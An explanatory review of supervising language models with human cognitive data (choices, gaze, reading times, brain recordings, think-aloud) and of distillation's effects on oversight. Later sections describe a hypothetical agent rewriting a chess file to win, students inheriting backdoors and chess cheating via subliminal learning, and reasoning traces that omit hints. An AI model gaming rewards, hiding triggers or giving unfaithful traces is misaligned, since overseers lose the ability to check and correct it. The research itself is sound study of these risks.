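Of the 45 models, 34 were more accurate than the human participants. Thirty of those 34 were less consistent with people than people were with each other, and their median consistency was 78% of the human level. The other four, led by Claude Opus 4.6, also had a human-like pattern of errors. All four are closed models, so outsiders can't tell whether human data, scale or some other part of their training produced that pattern.

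## Can human cognition supervise a language model, and does it supervise the process?

Human cognition can supervise a language model, but so far the training signal has mostly been people's answers and rarely how they reached them. This difference matters more for language models than for the vision models trained with AligNet or human attention maps, because a language model writes out intermediate steps that records of human thinking could in principle shape. Some researchers use a mathematical model of good reasoning as the teacher instead of measuring people.

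### A teacher that follows Bayes' rule

Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used a flight-booking game to teach language models to update their beliefs. A simulated user has hidden preferences about departure time, duration, number of stops and price. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the user chose. There are only 624 possible sets of preferences, so a simple program, the Bayesian Assistant, can keep a probability for each and update it after every choice:

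new(θ) = old(θ) × fit(θ) / Σ_θ′ old(θ′) × fit(θ′)

Here θ is one set of preferences, and fit(θ) is 1 if a user with those preferences would have made the observed choice and 0 otherwise. In a simpler case, a user is equally likely to care only about price, only about duration or only about stops. One flight costs $100 and takes ten hours with two stops, another costs $750 and takes four hours with none, and the third is in between. If the user picks the $750 flight, the program rules out a preference for low price, and the probability of each of the other two preferences rises from 1/3 to 1/2.

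Qiu and colleagues compared this teacher with an "oracle" that knew the user's preferences and was always right. Each teacher produced 6,240 five-round conversations, and the students learned to copy their teacher's recommendations through ordinary fine-tuning. The table shows the accuracy of one student, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. Guessing would score 33%.

| | Flights, after one round | Flights, after five | Hotels, after five | Web shopping, after five |
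|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 37% | 37% | 37% | 54% |
| Taught by the oracle | 50% | 61% | 53% | 61% |
| Taught by the Bayesian Assistant | 57% | 76% | 66% | 73% |
| Bayesian Assistant itself | 58% | 81% | 81% | |
| Human participants | 39% | 47% | | |

The Bayesian Assistant was the better teacher even though many of its recommendations were wrong, probably because its guesses depend only on the conversation, which the student also sees. The oracle's early recommendations depend on preferences the student can't know. Wrong answers alone didn't help. When Qiu and colleagues made the oracle recommend a random wrong flight 40% of the time, roughly matching the Bayesian Assistant's error rate, its student reached only 45%.

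The students trained only on flights, so the gains on hotels and shopping came from transfer. Shopping is the more useful test because real products vary in too many ways for anyone to write an exact Bayesian program. A student trained directly on shopping did even better, at 84%.

Qiu and colleagues describe their method as a form of distillation. It supervises answers, since the teacher's beliefs never appear in the conversations. In a follow-up experiment, they trained Gemma to state the preferences to which the Bayesian Assistant assigned the highest probability. They then tested both the recommendations Gemma made directly and those a program derived from its stated beliefs.

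| Trained on | Student's own recommendations | Recommendations worked out from its beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | 76% | 72% |
| Beliefs | 55% | 79% |
| Both | 78% | 79% |

Training on beliefs is closer to process supervision, because a belief about the user is a step towards a recommendation. But the student trained only on beliefs often described the user well and then recommended a flight that didn't fit the description. Teaching a model a correct intermediate step doesn't guarantee that the model will use it.

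### Distilling a prior

A Bayesian learner also has a prior, the probabilities it gives to different hypotheses before it sees any data. McCoy and Griffiths (2023), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, tried to transfer a prior to a neural network. They wanted to explain how people learn a language from so few examples. Their Bayesian model favours languages with short definitions, such as "one or more copies of AB", which gives the strings AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on. They repeated three steps thousands of times:

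1. Sample an artificial language from the prior.
2. Train a copy of the student network on some strings from that language and test it on others.
3. Use the copy's errors to adjust the original network's starting parameters, so that the next copy would learn this language better.

The Bayesian teacher only determines which languages the student practices on. The student never imitates the teacher's answers, so this is distillation in a loose sense.

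On 56 new artificial languages, the student learned from nearly as few examples as a Bayesian learner, while an ordinary network needed about ten times as many. McCoy and Griffiths then trained both networks on 8.5 million words that parents had spoken to children. The student's perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) was 19.67 with all the data, hardly better than the ordinary network's 19.75. The gap was much larger with a smaller network and a thirty-second of the data (51.2 against 57.4). The student was usually better with deeply repeated structures such as "the book on the chair in the room by the kitchen".

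*Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"* (Well, Tarshish and colleagues, 2026) argues that McCoy and Griffiths's method doesn't distil a prior. A prior should influence learning throughout, by weighing each hypothesis's simplicity against its fit to the data, but this method changes only where training starts. McCoy and Griffiths had trained the networks on small samples of each language for only 6 to 15 passes. When Well and colleagues trained the networks for longer, they fitted the training strings better but predicted new ones worse.

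The original test also covered only the 25 most frequent strings in each language. In one language, every string is a run of As followed by an equal number of Bs. After training on 1,000 strings with at most 16 As, a network got a perfect score on the original test. Well and colleagues found that the network predicted the end of the string correctly for up to 38 As and failed on all longer strings. The Bayesian learner had found the exact rule.

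These results undermine the claim that the student generalises like a Bayesian learner. The evidence that it outperforms an ordinary network is stronger, because McCoy and Griffiths trained and tested both networks the same way and changed only the starting parameters.

### Ten million human choices

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, used people as the teacher. They turned 160 psychology experiments into text to make a dataset called Psych-101, which contains about 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people. In a typical experiment, a person chooses repeatedly between two slot machines with unknown payouts, and the text records every choice and its result. Binz and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on this text to make a model called Centaur. They changed it only through a small set of added parameters, equal to 0.15% of the original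 number, and the loss counted only the tokens that recorded human responses:

L = −(1/N) × Σ_t log q(choice_t | instructions, earlier choices and results)

If 70 people in 100 would pick the left machine in a given situation, the model minimises its average loss by giving that choice a probability of 0.7. So training on single choices can also teach the model how divided people are, if similar situations come up often enough.

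The table shows this loss on data that Centaur hadn't trained on. Lower is better. The cognitive models are established psychological theories, written as formulas for particular kinds of task.

| Test | Centaur | Original Llama | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three slot machines instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
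| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | |

A loss of 0.44 means that Centaur typically gave a person's actual choice a probability of about 64%, compared with 56% for Llama. The gap in the third row exaggerates Centaur's advantage because the cognitive model used parameters fitted to a task with two machines. With three machines, it did little better than guessing, which would give a loss of 1.10. Centaur also predicted response times better than Llama or the cognitive models did, although its training included only choices.

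### What does Centaur predict from?

Critics accept that Centaur predicts choices well but doubt that it does so by modelling the task. People's choices follow patterns, such as repeating the previous choice, that a model can use without any information about the task. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* reports that Centaur beat the cognitive models even without a description of the task, but did worse than them on other tasks when it wasn't given earlier choices.

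Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested Centaur on the four tasks on which it had done best. It still beat the cognitive models on all four when the instructions were removed, and when a false instruction told it to answer "J" every time. When only the list of choices was left, it beat the cognitive models on two. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues, but it predicted better with the original instructions, so it wasn't ignoring them.

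The test with the false instruction is weaker evidence against the model than it seems. The record still showed a person making varied choices, and a model trained to predict that person's next choice should base its prediction on the record rather than on an instruction the person plainly wasn't following. The results without a task description are harder to dismiss.

A more serious problem appears when Centaur has to make choices by itself. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, distinguish predicting a person's next choice from generating a whole series of choices. Suppose one of two slot machines pays out more often for 50 rounds and the other for the next 50, and a person notices and switches once, in round 56. Always predicting a repeat of the last choice would be correct for 98 of the person's 99 choices after the first, but a model that followed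 this rule when playing by itself would never switch.

When Namazova and colleagues ran Centaur on this task, it adapted only weakly to the change, and in some runs it never switched. The original Llama predicted choices less well than Centaur but behaved more like the standard learning model used for comparison. On a card-sorting test outside Psych-101, a specialised cognitive model beat Centaur at both prediction and generation.

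This is again the weakness of off-policy training, because Centaur is trained on people's choices but has to continue from its own. It doesn't fail every such test, though. On a task with two slot machines, Binz and colleagues found that Centaur earned about as much as people did and explored in a similar way. Namazova and colleagues used the same task with different measures and found that, unlike people, Centaur didn't explore more when it had more rounds left. The two teams' conclusions about exploration are hard to reconcile.

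### Prediction and explanation

Even perfect predictions wouldn't settle whether Centaur models cognition. This resembles the standard objection to outcome supervision, that a right answer doesn't reveal the reasoning that produced it. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls Centaur a path towards a model of behaviour without cognition, because it proposes no mental mechanisms and could probably fit any data with enough regularity. University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* reports tests in which Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's. Binz told The New York Times (2025) that Centaur doesn't yet point to a new theory of the mind.

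Centaur can still help researchers improve a theory. Binz and colleagues studied an experiment in which people chose between two products that four experts had rated. DeepSeek-R1 proposed that people choose the product with more positive ratings and, if there is a tie, follow the most reliable expert. Written as a formula, this strategy scored 181.7 on a measure of fit where lower is better, compared with 72.5 for Centaur. The researchers then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted well and the formula didn't, and found that people had followed a more reliable expert against the majority. Replacing the strict rule with a weighted average of the two strategies lowered the score to 71.7. The new formula predicts as well as Centaur, and a psychologist can read it.

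### Reading times and eye movements

Unlike choices, which come at the end of thinking, eye movements happen during it. *Bridging Information-Seeking Human Gaze and Machine Reading Comprehension* (2020) reports an experiment that recorded the eye movements of 269 people doing a reading-comprehension task. The researchers trained a model to mimic how long people looked at each part of a text, given the question they were trying to answer. It did better than models without gaze data. It also did better than models trained on the gaze of people who hadn't seen the question, so gaze recorded during a search for an answer helped more than gaze from reading in general.

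Researchers can also use reading times to train a language model's predictions. People tend to spend longer on words that are hard to predict, so researchers estimate reading time from a word's surprisal, which is minus the logarithm of its probability. If a formula predicts 200 milliseconds plus 20 for each unit of surprisal, a word with a probability of 0.01 has a surprisal of 4.6 and a predicted time of 292 milliseconds. If people took only 250, raising the word's probability to about 0.08 would make the predicted time match. *Reverse-Engineering the Reader* (2024) reports that fine-tuning on real reading times improved predictions of new reading times. Fine-tuning on random times with the same average and spread generally made those predictions worse, so the improvement came from what the real times contained about readers.

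Ordinary language models already contain some of the information found in eye-tracking data. In *Probing for Reading Times*, Tsipidi, Kiegeland and colleagues (2026) used such data from five languages and found that the early layers of untuned models predict early measures of reading better than surprisal does. Surprisal was better for later measures such as total reading time. The best predictor varied greatly with the language and the measure, so a developer couldn't assume that one kind of gaze signal would work everywhere.

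### Brain recordings

Researchers have also fine-tuned models to predict brain activity. *Inducing brain-relevant bias in natural language processing models* (2019) showed that this was feasible, but noted that brain recordings are noisy. *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning* (2024) reports that speech models trained on brain responses became better at predicting the brain's processing of meaning, depended less on low-level features of the sound, and improved on several practical tasks.

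The method resembles the hint training in FitNets, with brain activity in place of the teacher's hidden layer. Brain activity occurs while a person is thinking, but a grader cannot mark a recording of it right or wrong, just as a grader cannot mark a hidden layer.

### Thinking aloud

Asking people to say what they are thinking gives the most direct record of human reasoning. *Scaling up the think-aloud method* (Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) recorded 640 people playing the Game of 24, in which players combine numbers by arithmetic to make 24. With 4, 7, 8 and 8, a player might try 4 × 8 − 8 = 24, notice the 7 is left over, and then find (7 − 8 ÷ 8) × 4. The researchers automatically transcribed the recordings and turned them into search graphs, which map the routes people tried. The automatic coding agreed moderately well with human coders.

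In *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior*, Xie, Jagadish and colleagues (2026) used language models to search for formulas that explain how people choose between risky options. When the search used think-aloud transcripts as well as choices, it found formulas that predicted new choices better. For 69.4% of participants, the formula was also of a different structural type from the one found using choices alone. Many formulas can fit the same choices, and the transcripts helped to narrow them down.

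Both projects used transcripts to study people, and neither used them to train a language model to reason. The case for training on think-aloud transcripts therefore rests on an analogy with written solutions, which have been used to train models successfully. Transcripts might teach a model more about abandoning bad ideas, since written solutions usually leave out the dead ends. Collecting enough transcripts would be expensive, and people may not voice every step.

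### Where human signals fit

The baker's problem shows how these signals differ. One person works out 24 − 15 = 9 and divides by 3, while another guesses 3. Both give the same answer, so training on choices treats them alike. Their spoken thoughts would certainly differ, and their eye movements probably would too, because only the person calculating needs to look at all the numbers.

| Human signal | What it constrains in the model | Closest machine method |
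|---|---|---|
| Choices, as in Psych-101 | The answer | Fine-tuning on a teacher's answers |
| Split votes on a label | The spread over answers | Soft labels |
| Reading times, through surprisal | The probability of each word | Soft labels |
| Similarity judgements, as in AligNet | The representation | Matching a teacher's representations |
| Brain recordings | The representation | Matching hidden layers |
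| Gaze and attention maps | Which parts of the input the model uses | Attention transfer |
| Think-aloud transcripts | The written steps | Copying a reasoning trace |

Most of these methods are distillation with people as the first teacher. Centaur is trained with the same loss as a student learning from a teacher's text, but on choices made by people. In AligNet, human judgements adjust one model, which then teaches others. Training on reading times through surprisal also supervises only the model's output, even though researchers measure those times while people are still reading. It changes the probability the model assigns to each word, but the model can compute that probability in any way.

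Gaze, attention maps and think-aloud transcripts come closer to process supervision because they constrain how the model reaches its answer. But like a teacher's reasoning traces, they give the model a process to imitate instead of grading the model's own steps, so a model trained on an unchecked transcript would also learn the speaker's mistakes.

Human step labels, such as the 800,000 in OpenAI's PRM800K dataset, are process supervision by people, but they don't measure human cognition the way gaze or response times do. An annotator who marks "24 − 15 = 12" as wrong is judging the model's step, and the label is the same whether the annotator did the subtraction mentally or on a calculator.

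### Should a model copy human thinking?

A model that copies human reasoning will also copy its biases and mistakes. In the flight game, a student model that imitated the human participants perfectly would have performed much worse than the Bayesian Assistant. Qiu and colleagues therefore say that most AI assistants should follow normative standards of reasoning rather than copy the ways people deviate from them.

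A process that works well for people may also suit a machine badly. A person has to move their eyes from word to word, while most language models can use the whole preceding text at once. McCoy and Griffiths' method aims at human-like learning. It worked less well on Transformers, the design behind current language models, than on an older kind of network that reads one word at a time. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) cites evidence that post-training, which is meant to make a model more useful, reduces its resemblance to human behaviour across model families and sizes, so its researchers started from models without post-training.

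A normative teacher avoids copying human errors, but it needs a definition of the best answer, which can rest on false assumptions. The Bayesian Assistant assumed that users always choose the flight that best fits their preferences. When 500 real people played the user, their choices often contradicted the preferences they had stated, and the Bayesian Assistant predicted those choices less well than its students did. The students had learned from its recommendations without picking up its rule that one inconsistent choice eliminates a hypothesis.

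A developer can also use human data selectively. Gaze recorded while people searched for an answer helped a reading model more than gaze from ordinary reading did, and AligNet brought a vision model's similarity judgments closer to people's while preserving most of what the model had already learned. With think-aloud transcripts, a developer could keep only those that reach the right answer, although some of these would be lucky guesses. The right selection depends on the model's purpose. A model meant to predict how people will behave needs their biases in its training data, while a subtraction tutor doesn't need their arithmetic mistakes, except perhaps to recognise them.

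## What else does a student inherit, and what does that mean for oversight?

Developers can select good training data only if they can tell what the data will teach. A student trained on a teacher's outputs can pick up traits that nobody reading those outputs would notice. This weakens oversight, meaning people's ability to check what a model does and correct it. Better oversight is one of the main reasons to want process supervision.

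### The safety case for supervising steps

Suppose a developer trains an AI agent to play chess against a program it can't beat, and the agent can edit the file that stores the position. If the grader checks only who won, the agent gets full marks for rewriting the file, but a grader that reads each step can reject the edit whatever the result. Outcome supervision rewards any method that raises the score, including ones nobody thought of, while process supervision is meant to reward only methods that people approve.

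Process supervision can also work when the outcome arrives too late to be useful. For example, an actuary can check the assumptions behind a model's pension advice today, thirty years before the results are known. This requires splitting the task into steps that a person can judge separately, as in iterated distillation and amplification.

Lightman and colleagues add that process supervision encourages reasoning people can follow, because it rewards steps that people endorse. Safer methods sometimes make a model perform worse, which is called an alignment tax. Process supervision performed better in their mathematics tests, so they call its tax negative, though they don't know how far this holds in other subjects. They also used the PRM only to choose among finished solutions, whereas a model trained on a PRM's scores can learn to exploit them.

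Competition may work against process supervision too. A developer can usually improve a measured result by training the whole system on it, but people may then be unable to explain what the system's parts do. A process with thousands of steps may also be no easier to understand than a system trained for one clear outcome.

### Do the written steps show the reasoning?

The safety case depends on a model's reasoning trace being faithful, meaning that it reflects what produced the answer. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this by adding hints to multiple-choice questions and checking whether models mentioned the hint when it changed their answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of such cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Both models are now old, so the figures may not apply to current ones.

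A model's written steps can be correct without being faithful to how it reached its answer. In the baker's problem, a model could take the answer 3 from a hint and then write three correct lines of arithmetic. A step grader would pass every line, although none of them produced the answer. Rewarding steps for looking good can also make them less informative, because a model can learn to write acceptable steps while reaching its answer another way.

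Distillation may add to the problem. In the medical study by Jiang and colleagues, the teacher wrote some of its traces after seeing the answer, so those traces don't show how it would have found the answer. The student writes its own trace without seeing the answer, so that trace may still guide its response, but it was trained partly on explanations that started from the answer.

### Does distillation keep the benefit?

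On-policy distillation keeps the benefit only if the teacher doesn't cheat. In the chess example, a teacher that never edits the file gives that step a very low probability, so distillation penalizes the edit, as a step grader would. A teacher that cheats gives the edit a high probability, so distillation encourages the student to cheat too. People can write down and revise the standard a step grader applies, while a teacher's standard is built into its probabilities.

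With distillation, oversight of the student therefore depends on oversight of the teacher. Research on *subliminal learning* shows that a developer who doubts the teacher cannot always rely on reading its outputs and deleting the bad examples.

### A preference hidden in numbers

Alex Cloud and colleagues reported subliminal learning in 2025. Their basic experiment has five steps:

1. The researchers give the teacher a system prompt (instructions placed before the conversation) telling it that it loves an animal, such as owls.
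2. The teacher continues short lists of random-looking numbers.
3. A program discards any reply that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
4. The researchers fine-tune a student on the remaining replies. The student starts as a copy of the same model, without the prompt about owls.
5. They ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student often names the teacher's favorite animal, although it was trained only on numbers. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and a teacher told to love cats. After training on 25,800 number sequences, one version of the student answered "cat" 87% of the time.

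*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues originally found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but for only four animals in Qwen. A preference for an animal also didn't pass from a GPT-4.1 teacher to a Qwen student, which suggests that the teacher and student need to share a starting model.

### Why the starting model matters

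Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in a small network that classifies handwritten digits. The network has ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs that stand for nothing. The teacher trains only on the digit outputs. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) explains that the extra outputs still change because they share the network's earlier layers. A student with the same starting parameters then learns to match the teacher's extra outputs, using only images of random noise.

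Kitkana and Arora ran this experiment 100 times in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026). On average, the student classified 55.3% of real digits correctly, compared with about 10% for guessing. It had never trained on a picture of a digit or on any of the digit outputs.

A theorem by Cloud and colleagues explains part of this. Let θ₀ be the shared starting parameters, and suppose a little training moves the teacher to θ₀ + d. The student lowers the squared distance between its outputs and the teacher's on some set of inputs. If the matrix J records how much each output changes with each parameter at θ₀, the two models' outputs differ by about J d. The student's first training step is then approximately

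s = η Jᵀ J d

where η is the learning rate. The dot product of the teacher's movement and the student's is

d · s = η || J d ||² ≥ 0

A squared length can't be negative, so the student's first step never points away from the teacher's change, whatever the inputs are. If the teacher's change affects the outputs at all, the student moves partly in the same direction and can pick up other effects of that change, such as a preference for owls.

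For example, suppose a model has two parameters, both 0, and training moves the teacher's to 0.2 and 0.1. The student is trained only on their sum, 0.3. With η = 0.5, its first step moves both of its parameters to 0.15, each closer to the teacher's value. This argument doesn't apply to a student built from a different model, because its parameters have different functions.

*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the theorem covers only a step near the shared start, whereas real training takes many steps. Kitkana and Arora therefore compared two directions throughout training: the one that matched the teacher's extra outputs and the one that would have improved digit recognition. The directions agreed on 78% of steps, but only slightly, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075. When they removed the shared part from each update, the student's digit recognition accuracy fell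 to 10.1%, but it matched the extra outputs as well as before. As in the Apple study of on-policy distillation, a tiny but consistent effect can accumulate, and removing it requires knowing in advance which trait to look for.

### How fragile is the effect?

Later studies disagree about when language models show subliminal learning. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) reports that Qwen was the most affected of three models and Ministral was largely unaffected. Nief and colleagues found no effect in Llama 3.1.

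Much of the dispute concerns low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap form of fine-tuning. It leaves each weight matrix W₀ unchanged and learns a small correction:

W = W₀ + (α / r) × B A

Here B and A are thin matrices, r is the rank and α sets the size of the correction. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a rank-1 correction has 8,192 adjustable numbers, while full fine-tuning adjusts all 16.8 million.

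Nief and colleagues found that the effect was strongest at middle ranks and disappeared with full fine-tuning, so they called it an artefact of LoRA. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also reports no effect with full fine-tuning in three models. But Nief and colleagues used the same learning rate for every rank. When Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each rank, the effect was strongest at rank 1 and weakened steadily as the rank rose. With full fine-tuning, a student trained on 25,800 examples answered "cat" only 3% of the time, but training on 500,000 examples produced a strong effect, so the effect doesn't require LoRA. The 87% figure is close to a worst case, though, because Feng and colleagues report each student at the learning rate that gave the strongest preference.

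They propose that a student with many adjustable parameters and few examples can memorise the sequences, while a tightly constrained student can't and instead makes a simpler change that accounts for them, such as becoming more like a model that loves cats. More unique examples also make memorising harder. Developers often constrain fine-tuning to prevent unwanted side effects, but in these experiments the constraints made this side effect stronger.

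The effect also depends on the prompt. Nief and colleagues trained a student on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, using a system prompt that identified the student as ChatGPT. The student named a wolf in 97.9% of its answers when tested with the same system prompt, but in only 13.0% when the system prompt was empty. An auditor who tests a model with the wrong prompt could therefore miss a trait that users would see.

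Using a teacher and student from different model families gives some protection, but Feng and colleagues still found weak transfer between them. They also describe a related experiment in which the teacher answers ordinary instructions and a filter removes references to the teacher's preference. The preference can still pass to students from other model families, apparently through faint clues in the text that a careful reader can often find.

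### Skills, hidden triggers and cheating

In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested traits more complex than a harmless preference for an animal, using teachers and students that shared a base model. They filtered out anything related to each trait before training the student.

| Trait | Student's training data | Teacher | Student | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
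| Counting letters correctly | Answers to unrelated instructions | 95.2% | 59.8% | 27.3% (untrained model) |
| Replying in French when the prompt contains a female name | Number sequences | 95.5% | 23.5% | 0.0% (male names) |
| Cheating at chess | Number sequences | Nearly 100% | 58.3% | 10.9% (untrained model) |

The French replies are a *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger. The student learned both the trigger and the response, though its training data contained neither names nor French. In the chess test, the model can win only by tampering with the game. Students trained on numbers from unsteered or randomly altered teachers cheated no more than the untrained model, so training on numbers doesn't cause cheating by itself.

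Soft labels seem to carry hidden traits better than sampled text does. The backdoor and chess students trained on the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely tokens. When the backdoor student trained only on the tokens the teacher had picked, it needed 50 times as many examples and replied in French at most 17.0% of the time. In another test, the teacher learned to predict the outputs of a small random neural network. A student trained on the teacher's probabilities for unrelated words explained 38% of the variation in those outputs, while one trained on words sampled from the teacher explained none.

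This could matter for on-policy distillation, which also uses the teacher's probabilities. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports experiments in which one model wrote the training text and another was the teacher. The student picked up misalignment (behaviour that conflicts with what people intend) mainly from the teacher. A well-behaved teacher could even correct a misaligned student using the kind of text that had misaligned it.

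In on-policy distillation, the student writes all the text, so filtering that text wouldn't remove the teacher's influence. Developers who merge several specialists into one student often start them all from the same base model, and subliminal learning is strongest between models that share a base. These facts don't show that hidden traits spread in those systems, and Feng and colleagues say it is unclear whether their findings hold for on-policy self-distillation.

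### Leaving an ability behind

Distillation can also help remove a dangerous ability. *Unlearning* methods train a model to stop using an ability, such as helping someone make a weapon, but a little fine-tuning usually brings it back. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) found in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that distilling the unlearned model into a new student makes the removal last longer.

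In one experiment, researchers trained a small model on English and Korean, and a second model, the *oracle*, on English alone. They then trained two students to match the oracle's outputs, one starting from the bilingual model and the other from random parameters. Both matched it almost perfectly. But when the researchers fine-tuned the students on Korean, the one that had started from the bilingual model relearned the language quickly, while the other learned it about as slowly as the oracle. Models that behave almost identically can therefore differ in what they could easily learn to do.

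The method also worked when an imperfect, unlearned model replaced the oracle as the teacher. Training a student from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried starting from a damaged copy of the teacher:

θ_student = (1 − α) × θ_teacher + α β N

N is random noise, β sets its strength, and α (unrelated to LoRA's α) sets how much of the teacher's parameters to erase. Raising α makes the ability harder to relearn, but the student needs more training to recover the abilities it should keep. At its strongest setting, this method was as robust as retraining from scratch on perfectly filtered data. It used 60% to 80% as much computation as retraining and needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

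On a more realistic test involving knowledge relevant to biological and cyber weapons, the method made relearning harder but lowered general knowledge scores by an average of 4.88%. Other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect they trained the student too little, since they used only 0.015% as much data as the original pretraining.

The work on unlearning and subliminal learning suggests starting the student from new parameters when hidden traits are a concern. That doesn't guarantee safety, because a teacher's probabilities can still reveal an ability it rarely uses. Hinton and colleagues' student, for example, learned to recognise the digit 3 without having seen one. Lee and colleagues also got weaker results when the unlearning method had suppressed the ability less completely.

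### Are human-like models easier to oversee?

A model that organises the world as people do might be easier to predict, since people could expect it to struggle with the same cases they do. Some indirect evidence supports this. AligNet's students became less certain about the image comparisons that people answered slowly, and Colin and colleagues found that models with human-like broad categories had features people understood better. But the result on features is only a correlation, and the AligNet study measured how well models match people, not how well people can predict models. In a direct test, people would guess a model's answers before and after it was trained on human data.

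Human-like mistakes could also make oversight harder. Suppose a model is wrong in 10% of cases and a human reviewer misses a tenth of those mistakes, so 1% of cases contain an uncaught error. If the model's mistakes became more like the reviewer's own, the reviewer might miss half of them, and uncaught errors would rise to 5% of cases.

Comparing representations may help to detect inherited traits even if the model isn't human-like. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that training on numbers alone moved students' representations of unrelated images towards the teacher's trait in 53 of 56 cases. The shift was similar whether the teacher loved or hated the trait. Students named crimson as their favourite colour 65% of the time when their teacher was told to love it, but only 3% of the time when the teacher was told to hate it. Comparing representations therefore detected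 an influence that asking about favourites would mostly have missed, but it didn't show whether the teacher loved or hated the trait.

### Why developers hide reasoning traces

Outsiders often can't check a leading model's reasoning because its developer withholds the raw traces. A competitor could use them to train a copy, and Li, Cao and colleagues needed only 17,000 traces to greatly improve a student model. When OpenAI introduced its o1 reasoning model in September 2024, it showed users a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the raw traces and named competitive advantage among its reasons. According to Just Security, Anthropic disclosed in February 2026 that three Chinese companies had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude, partly to extract its reasoning.

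In a cybersecurity advisory from September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of copying American models without permission. They call distillation "a legitimate and useful technique" but object to its use to extract restricted abilities, including reasoning traces, in breach of the American developers' terms. Some of the advisory's dates are inconsistent. The agencies say DeepSeek copied models for R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but their list of copied models includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. Neither could have helped train the original R1, which was released in January 2025.

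China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded, and DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.AI didn't immediately respond to a request for comment, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). Chen and Li (2026) report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that the commerce ministry described distillation as a common, neutral technique that American companies use too. DeepSeek had earlier told the reviewers of its *Nature* paper that R1 didn't learn from reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models.

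Hiding traces makes copying harder, but it also limits independent research. Jiang and colleagues could count the false steps in a student's reasoning because they had its full text. With only a summary, outsiders can't tell whether the full trace contained a false step or an admission of cheating. The US agencies also advise companies to subtly alter their models' answers to suspected copiers. A safety researcher who sends thousands of automated questions may look like a copier, and could publish findings about answers that ordinary users never receive.
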